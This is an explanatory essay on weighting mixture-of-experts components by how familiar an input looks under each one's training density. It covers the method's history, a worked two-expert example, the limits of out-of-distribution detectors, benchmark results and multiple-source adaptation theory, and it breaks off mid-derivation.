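# Trusting a model component in proportion to how familiar the input looks

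## The proposal, a small example and the argument for it

A machine-learning system can combine several models, each trained on different data, using a rule that sets how much each one counts towards the final answer. One family of rules gives the most weight to the model whose training data most resembles the input. Hospitals do something similar when they send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist and a patient with blurred vision to the eye clinic. This approach is meant to make the system safer on unfamiliar inputs than a single model would be. No model dominates the answer on inputs far from its own training data, and when an input suits none of the models, the poor match can trigger a warning.

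*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes an early working case, in which small neural networks steered a test vehicle from camera images. One network was trained on one-lane roads and another on two-lane roads. Each also reconstructed the camera image from its own compressed internal code, and did this well only if the image resembled those in its training. The system ran the networks side by side, let the one with the best reconstruction steer, and slowed the vehicle as reconstruction got worse. It drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour. On a quarter-mile stretch that widened from one lane to two, one network's reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with its steering error. Pomerleau attributed this to the networks' small size and narrow training, which left them unable to encode an arbitrary scene. A larger network might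 reconstruct an unfamiliar road well and still steer badly.

### Terms and the weighting rule

An *expert* is a model, or part of a model, trained on or specialised to some portion of the data. A *router*, or gate, is the rule or network that sets a *weight* for each expert on each input. The weights are never negative and add up to one. If $f_k(x)$ is the output of expert $k$ on input $x$, and $w_k(x)$ its weight, the output of the whole system is

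$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, f_k(x).$$

*Hard routing* gives one expert a weight of one and the others zero, as in Pomerleau's vehicle. *Soft routing* divides the weight among several experts and averages their outputs.

The formula leaves open where the weights come from. One way to base them on familiarity is to use *density*: the probability, per unit of input space, that a distribution fitted to some body of data gives to an input. Density is high where training examples crowd together and low where they are sparse. Let $p_k(x)$ be the density of expert $k$'s training inputs at $x$, and let $\pi_k$ be a prior, meaning the share of inputs one expects to fall to expert $k$ before looking at $x$. The rule is then

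$$w_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $w_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from expert $k$'s training distribution, assuming it came from one of the experts' distributions.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike those in a system's training data. Inputs can be OOD to different degrees, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) points out that any system that learns from past data and then works in the present is always somewhat out of distribution. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the input to a person or a safer default.

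A *silent failure* is a wrong or unsafe output that no weight, confidence score or alarm flags. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applies the term to incorrect predictions with high confidence scores. Good *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right, does not rule such failures out. A model that states 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but it also states 90% confidence in the tenth case, when it is wrong. Agreement between runs, or between models, is also less reassuring than one might expect. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, the faulty patches that one model wrote for the same task over five runs were nearly identical, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently on heavily overlapping sets of tasks.

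### Two experts on a line

Suppose that inputs are single numbers. Expert A's training inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. Expert B's follow $N(4,1)$. The priors are equal, so they cancel. A normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 has density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2} \approx 0.3989\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2}.$$

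The input $x = 1$ lies one unit from A's mean and three units from B's, so

$$p_A(1) = 0.3989\, e^{-0.5} = 0.2420, \qquad p_B(1) = 0.3989\, e^{-4.5} = 0.0044,$$

$$w_A(1) = \frac{0.2420}{0.2420 + 0.0044} = 0.982.$$

B gets the remaining 0.018. If A's output here is 10 and B's is 20, soft routing returns 10.18 and hard routing returns 10, a difference that doesn't matter for most purposes.

At $x = 2$ the input is two units from each mean. Both densities equal $0.3989\, e^{-2} = 0.0540$, so each expert gets a weight of one half. With the same outputs as before, soft routing returns 15, which neither expert output. If the outputs are steering angles around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, their average may steer into the obstacle. Hard routing avoids averaging but needs a way to break the tie.

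Cancelling the common factors gives the weight for every input at once:

$$w_A(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4x-8}}.$$

A's weight falls quickly, from 0.982 at $x = 1$ to 0.018 at $x = 3$. Unequal priors move the point of even split a little. If A's prior is 0.75, its weight at $x = 2$ is also 0.75, and the even split moves to about $x = 2.27$. The two densities affect the weights only through their ratio, which matters for inputs far from both experts. The calculation also doesn't use the experts' outputs, so A would still get a weight of 0.982 at $x = 1$ if it were wrong about every input near 1.

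### Where the rule came from

Mixtures of experts began as a way to learn faster. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) observed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* that a single network trained on several different subtasks learns slowly because adjustments for one subtask disturb the others. They divided the work among several small networks, the experts, and added a gating network. A softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turned the gating network's scores into probabilities. During training, an expert gained responsibility for a case if its error on that case was smaller than the weighted average of all the experts' errors.

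Jacobs and colleagues tested their mixtures of experts on telling four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight experts got 90% of the test cases right, as did ordinary networks of similar size, but the mixtures trained faster. With four experts, training took 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for the smaller of the ordinary networks. The gate learned which expert did best on which training cases, but it did not estimate how common or rare an input was.

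Xu, Jordan and Hinton (1995) introduced the density rule a few years later, also to reduce computation. In *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, they gave each expert its own distribution over inputs, typically a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and set the weights by Bayes' rule as above. The softmax gate had required a slow numerical search within every round of training. With Gaussian densities, each round had an exact solution, and training in a two-expert simulation took about 1.35 million arithmetic operations instead of 5.3 million.

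Xu and colleagues also noted that the two kinds of gate coincide when the softmax scores take a particular form. In the example above, a softmax gate whose two scores differ by $8 - 4x$ produces the same weights as the two Gaussians, even if no one fitted a density. So one cannot tell from the weights alone whether a gate tracks familiarity; one has to know how its designers trained it. *Mixtures of Gaussian Process Experts with SMC²* (2022) gives the names now in use. Generative mixtures model the inputs together with the outputs, while discriminative mixtures model only the outputs given the inputs and so need no assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

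Tresp and Taniguchi (1995) gave the plainest early statement of the proposal in *Combining Estimators Using Non-Constant Weighting Functions*, which appeared in the same conference volume as the Gaussian gate. They argued that a module's weight should express its competence or certainty at $x$, and that one natural measure of this is how much of its training data lay near $x$. They split 170 records of Boston house prices into two groups of clusters and trained one network on each group. Alone, the networks had errors of 0.69 and 1.19. Weighting them by the density of their training data near the input reduced the error to 0.45, slightly better than the 0.48 from weighting each network by the certainty of its own prediction. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the two networks' training data together covered the kinds of house in the test. The result mainly concerns how to divide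 familiar inputs between experts, and it provides almost no evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

Designers still use both ideas. In *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models*, Gong, He and Zhang (2026) put a learned softmax gate on top of separate generative models, some of them already trained, and proved that under certain conditions the gate learns to identify which models are relevant to which inputs. Like the gate from 1991, it learns from how well each model's output matches observed data. A density gate has no such feedback when it is used, so it has to rely on resemblance instead.

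### The safety argument

AI safety research has long been concerned with unfamiliar inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a model that is trained on one distribution and deployed on another, where it may perform badly while its confidence stays high. According to the paper, a safe system in that position should often perform well on the new distribution, and should recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Weighting by familiarity seems to offer both. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, dispute for soft routing what they describe as a common intuition, that a system with a reliable mathematics expert and a reliable history expert should stay reliable when the mix of questions changes.

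Spelled out, the safety argument has four premises:

1. Familiarity can be measured.
2. The expert most familiar with an input is competent on it.
3. The weights show when no expert is familiar with the input.
4. A competent component behaves safely.

When an input resembles some expert's data, the argument is that measured familiarity indicates competence, and competence leads to safe behaviour. If the input resembles no expert's data, the weights must show this, and the system must have a *fallback*, something safe to do when it trusts no expert. The obvious fallback is to ask a person, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that this may not be an option in time-critical situations. Because the two cases are separate, one premise can fail without defeating the whole scheme. For example, a system whose weights never gave warning could still be the better one on inputs that some expert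 knows well.

Measuring familiarity is trivial in the two-expert example because the densities are given. A real system has to estimate them from a finite sample of images, sentences or sensor readings. The premise fails if the best available measure rates inputs from a plainly different source as highly as the expert's own training data. It is also doubtful if two reasonable measures rank the experts in opposite orders and there is no reason to prefer either measure. Methods that model the inputs can also go badly wrong when the assumed family of distributions does not contain the true one.

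*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* linked familiarity to competence as early as 1994. It treated novel inputs as an important source of error in industrial uses of neural networks and studied how reliability varied with novelty. A general link of this kind is weaker than the premise, which concerns the particular expert that the router picks. An input with high density under an expert's training data would refute the premise if that expert were unreliable on it, or if an expert less familiar with it did better. Tresp and Taniguchi give an example of the second case, in which one expert reads American handwritten digits very well and another, trained on too few examples, reads European ones poorly. A European digit may be most familiar to the European expert, but the American expert may still read it more accurately.

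A component can also become less competent on inputs that look familiar if the right answers to them have changed since training, because input density does not measure this change. Many methods assume that the right answer to a given input stays the same, which is called the covariate shift assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this assumption very strong, and untestable because correct answers for the new inputs are usually missing. It warns that the assumption could lead to silent failures.

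Besides choosing between experts, the weights have to signal when an input is unfamiliar to all of them. A single input that is foreign to every expert but produces weights like those of a familiar input shows that this signal can fail. How much that matters depends on how common such inputs are and whether some other signal catches them. Writers differ on how close the field is to a dependable signal. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* says that automatic detection of out-of-distribution data is increasingly possible and lets systems fail safely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers fast models that hand hard cases to slower ones. It still lists as an open question which signals, beyond low confidence, reliably identify those cases.

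The step from competence to safe behaviour is easy to overlook because the standard illustrations show incompetence causing harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot takes harsh factory chemicals into an office, and an agent that misjudges demand overloads a power grid. It does not follow from such cases that competence prevents harm. An expert that is both accurate and harmful on the same kind of input would refute the premise. For instance, a chemistry model trained on synthesis papers could correctly answer a request for a poison precisely because it had seen so much similar material. If that request is at $x = 1$ in the example, expert A receives a weight of 0.982 and answers correctly, and the weights do not distinguish the request from a harmless one.

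## What it means for an input to be familiar

Researchers usually estimate how familiar an input is from its density under a generative model, its Mahalanobis distance, its distance to the nearest training examples or, for text, its perplexity.

### Four measures

A *generative model* learns to imitate its training data, and many such models can compute a density $p_\theta(x)$ for any input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The density of an image is an unwieldy number, so researchers usually convert it to bits per dimension:

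$$b(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in the input, 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Fewer bits mean a higher density and so, by this measure, a more familiar image. Every pixel contributes, so a large patch of smooth sky can affect the result more than the aeroplane in front of it.

*Mahalanobis distance* uses a network's internal representation in place of the raw input. Let $e(x)$ be the features of $x$, meaning the list of numbers in the network's last layer before its output. The designer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

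$$d_M(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100. An input 10 units from the class average scores 100 if the shift is in the first feature and only 1 if it is in the second. Novelty in a feature that already varies a lot therefore adds little to the score.

Mahalanobis distance also misses differences that the network never learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly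 chosen OOD input is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Distance to the nearest training examples drops the assumption that each class forms one bell-shaped cloud. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example to $x$, the measure is

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \hat e(x) - \hat e(x_{(k)}) \rVert,$$

where $\hat e$ means the features scaled to length one. It relies on the same features, so dogs that overlap with cats defeat it too. The choice of $k$ also matters. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled training example makes everything near it look familiar, while a large $k$ makes a small but genuine group of training examples look strange.

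*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_T$, then

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per token, so perplexity is the text counterpart of bits per dimension. Low perplexity can mean that a text is familiar or only that it is easy to predict. A phrase repeated fifty times soon becomes predictable even if nothing like it was in the training data, and a rare surname makes an ordinary sentence score as less familiar than it is.

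### House numbers and photographs

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that turns an image into random noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute densities exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of house-number images it had never seen. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher density, and over 3,072 dimensions the gap amounts to a factor of about $2^{3300}$.

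The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted, not just a few outliers. The same thing happened with a Glow trained on pictures of clothing, which averaged 2.958 bits on new clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits. Models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of image they were trained on. So did two quite different types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained Glows or stopping training early made almost no difference. Images of a single colour scored as the most familiar of all, at 0.589 bits.

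A system that raises an alarm when density falls too low would not catch this failure. The failure matters less when choosing between experts. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on house numbers, and it averaged 2.057 bits on new ones, against 2.389 for the model trained on photographs. A router comparing those two densities would send a typical house number to the right expert, with odds of about $2^{1000}$ to one, but the problem remains when no expert has trained on house numbers.

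### Proposed causes and repairs

Simple statistics explain part of this. Expert A from the earlier example was trained on inputs from $N(0,1)$, so its log density at $x$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. On its own data, $x^2$ averages 1. On foreign inputs from $N(0, 0.25)$, which are closer to zero on average, $x^2$ averages only 0.25. Their average log density is therefore higher by $(1-0.25)/2 = 0.375$, and they look more familiar to A than its own data. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the gap grows to 1,152.

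Images of house numbers have similar average pixel values to the photographs in CIFAR-10, but they vary less. Their total variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which this difference in variance alone gives house numbers the higher density, whatever parameters the model learns. When they moved the pixels of both sets towards mid-grey, the densities rose as the approximation predicted.

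The same group then proposed a different way of reading the density. Most samples from a high-dimensional distribution do not lie where its density is highest. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions the peak is at the centre, where the density is $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical sample, yet nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away from it. The region that holds nearly all the samples is the *typical set*. An input with unusually high density can be as foreign to it as one with unusually low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test on a batch of $M$ inputs, which counts as OOD if

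$$\Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - H\Big| > \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training data, and $\epsilon$ comes from repeated samples of held-out data.

With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while also flagging 1% of ordinary batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with more classes, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each held 150 images. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the densities of faces and of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value, so no test based on density could separate the two reliably. A router usually has to judge one input at a time, and the result for pairs suggests the test would miss most single house numbers. A later variant uses the slope of the log density around the input.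 *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) credits it with better results on several benchmarks but acknowledges that the typical-set explanation has critics.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed simplicity. Simple images are cheap to encode under almost any model, which would account for the flat colours. Their remedy, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, is to compress the image with a general-purpose program and subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

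$$S(x) = b(x) - L(x).$$

A higher score means the input is less familiar. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph, while the compressor needs 2.6 and 4.5. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −0.2 and −1.0, which correctly mark the house number as less familiar. Serrà and colleagues found that the corrected score matched or beat existing detectors on a wide range of data sets. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same sensitivity to complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and corrected for it similarly.

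*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reached a related repair from genetics, where a laboratory wants to know if a DNA sequence comes from a bacterium absent from the training data. Background statistics, such as the overall mix of the four DNA letters, heavily affected the density. The proposed score subtracts the log density under a second model that captures only the background:

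$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

The compression score has the same form, since a compressor implicitly assigns a probability to every image. Both repairs measure how much more probable an input is under the training data than under some alternative, rather than how probable it is on its own. Someone has to choose that alternative, and a poor choice can bring the original problem back.

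### The same data in other coordinates

These repairs may still be needed even if density models improve. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data.

Imagine a factory that makes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres long, where the density of edge length $x$ is $p(x) = x/4$. One could equally well record each cube's face area, $x^2$, or its volume, $x^3$. All three descriptions carry the same information, because any one of them determines the other two. To convert a density from $x$ to a new coordinate $z = f(x)$, one divides by the rate at which the new coordinate stretches the old one:

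$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

For face area the divisor is $2x$, and for volume it is $3x^2$.

| What the factory records | Density of the smallest cube | Density of the largest cube |
|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Face area | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Volume | 0.083 | 0.028 |

The largest cube has three times the probability density of the smallest when cubes are measured by edge length, the same density when they are measured by area, and a lower density when they are measured by volume. Even with no estimation error, a detector that flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest density would pick those with edges under 1.18 centimetres if it used lengths, and those with edges over 2.93 centimetres if it used volumes.

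Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, one can choose any positive score for each point and find an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density equal to that score. In one dimension, replacing each value with the fraction of the data below it makes the density 1 everywhere, so the typicality test also passes everything. In two or more dimensions, one can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. They argue that if being an anomaly is a property of the object, whether the object is flagged shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

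Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector, but they point out that pixel values already depend on camera settings, image processing and resizing, which nobody chose with anomalies in mind. They also construct an image in which black pixels are about a thousand times more common than white ones but have the same density, because they are spread over about a thousand times more of the colour space. Splitting text into tokens involves similar arbitrary choices.

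Others attribute the CIFAR-10 result to estimation error in the model. They argue that if the true distribution of photographs gives house numbers a density of exactly zero, no change of coordinates can raise it, and a good enough model would catch them. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every density positive. That rules out exact zeros, but with only slight noise the true density at a house number would still be minute in ordinary pixel coordinates, whereas Glow's was enormous. Estimation error therefore probably explains part of the result, though removing it would not yield a definition of an anomaly.

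The argument does not affect the weighting rule. The rule divides one density by another in the same coordinates, so the stretching factor cancels. Expert A's weight at $x = 1$ is 0.982 whether one records $x$, $x^3$ or any other quantity that determines $x$. But an alarm would depend on the absolute level of the density, which does change with the coordinates.

The cancellation requires a common set of coordinates. Two separately trained networks have different features, so a router can't compare a Mahalanobis distance of 40 in one with a distance of 60 in the other until both are put on the same scale. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, face a version of this problem in a detector whose experts are different sets of layers of one network. While training their router, they take the difference between each expert's score and the threshold that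 95% of familiar images pass, then divide it by the spread of that expert's scores.

### Missing features and new ones

Feature-based measures don't compare pixels directly, but they depend on what a network has learned to represent. The 2022 *familiarity hypothesis* holds that deep detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by detecting new ones. Training does not push the network to develop features for things it never sees. A classifier's raw score for a class is a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j w_j z_j$, and many of these respond to a particular pattern such as fur or a wheel. An unknown object activates fewer of them, so the highest class score drops, which detectors use as a sign of novelty.

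If that is right, a familiar object half hidden behind a tree would trigger a false alarm, because some of its features are missing. An image with a car in the foreground and an unknown vehicle behind it would trigger no alarm, because the car supplies all the features of a car. The second error is more dangerous for a router, which would trust the car expert fully. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) predicts consistent misses of this kind whenever an anomaly consists of features that the network doesn't capture well.

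*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar known one. An expert on garden birds would be most likely to make this mistake with a new species that looks almost like a robin.

A network may retain more than the hypothesis implies. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that networks pick up some information about unfamiliar features, but small weights in the final layer then suppress whatever doesn't help to separate the known classes. Their detector uses features from before and after this suppression. It significantly outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of network, and removing either set of features made it worse. This suggests that better detectors can recover some of the missing signal from existing networks, though not information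 the networks never encoded.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that, by Bayes' rule, whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. A density model estimates only the denominator, $p(x)$, and a classifier estimates neither term. A classifier's features show whether its representation of the input is atypical, and its confidence shows whether it can distinguish between the known classes for that input.

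One of their examples shows that a much worse model of the familiar data can make a better detector. The familiar data follow $N(0,1)$ and the OOD data follow $N(2,1)$. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.855, because inputs far to the left score as just as unfamiliar as those equally far to the right. A density centred infinitely far to the left fits the familiar data terribly, but it ranks inputs by how far right they lie and gives an AUROC of about 0.921. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real features from a network trained on ImageNet, where detection improved the more they degraded the fitted covariance matrix.

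One study separated the sources of error by training an "oracle", a simple classifier with access to the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples that a real detector lacks. Where even the oracle fails, the features don't contain enough information to tell OOD inputs from familiar ones. On a hard OOD set built to differ from ImageNet only in its classes, this irreducible error was still over 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing which kinds of OOD input the detector will face.

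Confidence scores did no better when Li and colleagues tested a language model that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted over 95% of inputs from one other data set and 92% from another. One of those sets poses the same task in different sentences, so accepting its inputs may have been reasonable. This fits Li and colleagues' point that designers need to decide whether a system should detect a change in its inputs or cope with it. Coping matters more for a router, because a detector that rejects every slightly different input would turn away many that an expert could handle.

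Defenders of detection have mostly offered partial replies. One is that some of the worst results come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) recorded an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The test labeled memos as OOD, but the network had trained on memos, and they were among the examples that defined familiarity, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

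In the corrected tests, a classifier that had seen labelled OOD examples still achieved AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 over 19 clean settings, and no detector without such examples matched it. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier reached 0.882. Balachandran calls signals that can be found only with labels decodable but not detectable, and considers the finding complementary to the 2025 critique.

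*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled OOD data tend to do better, provided that the data are complete and relevant. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like the known classes. They also found that training a classifier to be unsure about outliers cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

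De la Jara and colleagues avoid that last drawback by leaving their starting model unchanged. The model is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. For each image, a router selects which of CLIP's layers to use for detection. The router is trained on web pictures of things outside the known classes. On ImageNet, the detector accepted on average 18.9% of OOD images as familiar, compared with about 33.5% for the best fixed choice of layers, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Replacing the web pictures with synthetic outliers made from the training images raised the router's figure to 27.4%. Outliers can therefore be useful without exactly matching the eventual OOD inputs, although the web pictures were deliberately a mixture of near and distant subjects.

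### How well detectors do now

Most current comparisons use OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides its tests into *near-OOD* sets, which resemble the training classes, and *far-OOD* sets, which are clearly different. Papers do not always classify a dataset the same way. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as near-OOD for ImageNet, while *OODD* (2025), following OpenOOD, lists it as far-OOD.

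Two of the usual baselines measure confidence. Maximum softmax is the probability the classifier gives its top class, and the energy score combines the raw scores of all classes into one number. *AOE* (2026) includes results for maximum softmax on CIFAR, and *OODD* includes results for the energy score on ImageNet. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer CLIP-based detector that also compares images with descriptions of things outside the known classes. In the table, false acceptance, which papers usually write as FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

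| Familiar data | Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False acceptance, near | False acceptance, far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 48% | 32% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax | 0.803 | 0.778 | 55% | 59% | *AOE* |
| ImageNet-1K | Energy score | 0.759 | 0.895 | 69% | 38% | *OODD* |
| ImageNet-1K | CLIP-based | 0.842 | 0.967 | 61% | 18% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |

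The last row gives one near set and one far set, and the others give averages. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, the detector accepts six in ten of the near-OOD images at this threshold. A stricter threshold would reject more of them, but also more familiar images. Far-OOD inputs can be very easy to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the same CLIP-based detector accepted none of the handwritten digits in the test. A router's alarm would therefore work best on inputs far outside an expert's field and worst on those just outside it, which people are also least likely to spot.

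Unfamiliar inputs can be easier to detect in text than in these images. *AP-OOD* (2026) measures distance in a language model's internal representations of a text and reports an average AUROC of 0.964 for summarisation, with a false acceptance rate of 16%.

The ranking of the measures also changes with the test. In an ImageNet comparison in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance beats maximum softmax on pictures of textures (AUROC 0.898 to 0.824) but loses on pictures of wildlife (0.637 to 0.884). *RankOOD* (2025) reports that Mahalanobis distance falsely accepts 79% of near-OOD photographs, compared with 55% for maximum softmax.

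Results on medical scans differ from those on ImageNet. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) scores detectors by precision and recall on a scale up to 100. On near-OOD scans, distance to the nearest training examples scored 93.9 and Mahalanobis distance scored 92.7, while two popular methods that adjust a network's activations before scoring them reached only 55.2 and 49.1. All four scored above 97 on far-OOD scans. A hospital that chose its measure from the ImageNet results could easily choose badly, and it would need examples of the unfamiliar scans to find out.

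## When weighting by training density is proved to work

Even if a designer knew the exact density of every expert's training data at every input, Premise 2 would need an argument, because an expert that has seen many similar inputs may still handle them badly. The best argument comes from research on *multiple-source adaptation*, which studies how to combine experts from several source domains into one system for a new population. For example, several hospitals might each have a model trained on records that privacy rules forbid them to pool.

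### Why fixed weights fail

Let there be $K$ source domains. Domain $k$ has density $D_k$ and an expert $h_k$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad an output is, from 0 for a perfect one up to some maximum $M$. Each expert has an average loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own domain. The *target* is the distribution of inputs that the finished system will meet. In the simplest case it is a mixture of the source domains, with density

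$$D_\lambda(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k D_k(x),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the share of inputs that come from domain $k$. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, analyse the *distribution-weighted rule*

$$h_z(x) = \frac{\sum_k z_k D_k(x)\, h_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)}.$$

This is the density rule from the two-expert example in different notation. The designer chooses the numbers $z_k$, which must be non-negative and add up to one, like priors, but need not equal the true shares $\lambda_k$.

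An obvious alternative is to give each expert the same weight on every input. A tiny example shows what can go wrong. There are two inputs, $a$ with the correct answer 1 and $b$ with the correct answer 0. Expert A's domain contains only $a$, and A always outputs 1. Expert B's domain contains only $b$, and B always outputs 0. Each expert is perfect on its own domain. If A has a fixed weight $w$, the combined output is $w$ on both inputs, which is off by $1-w$ at $a$ and by $w$ at $b$. On an even mixture the average error is

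$$\tfrac12(1-w) + \tfrac12 w = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $w$ is. The density-weighted rule gives A all the weight at $a$ and B all the weight at $b$, so its error is zero.

Fixed weights can also perform badly under other loss functions. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) show in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* that the squared error in this example is at least 1/4. They also construct a case with $K$ perfect experts in which any fixed weighting has a log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) of at least $\log K$ on some mixture. With ten experts, that is about 2.3, the same loss as guessing uniformly among ten answers.

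### The proof for a known mixture

If the designer knows the shares $\lambda_k$, setting $z_k = \lambda_k$ guarantees an average loss of at most $\epsilon$. Write $f(x)$ for the correct answer, which for now is the same in every domain. The average loss on the target is

$$\sum_x D_\lambda(x)\; \ell\!\left(\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k D_k(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}\, h_k(x),\; f(x)\right).$$

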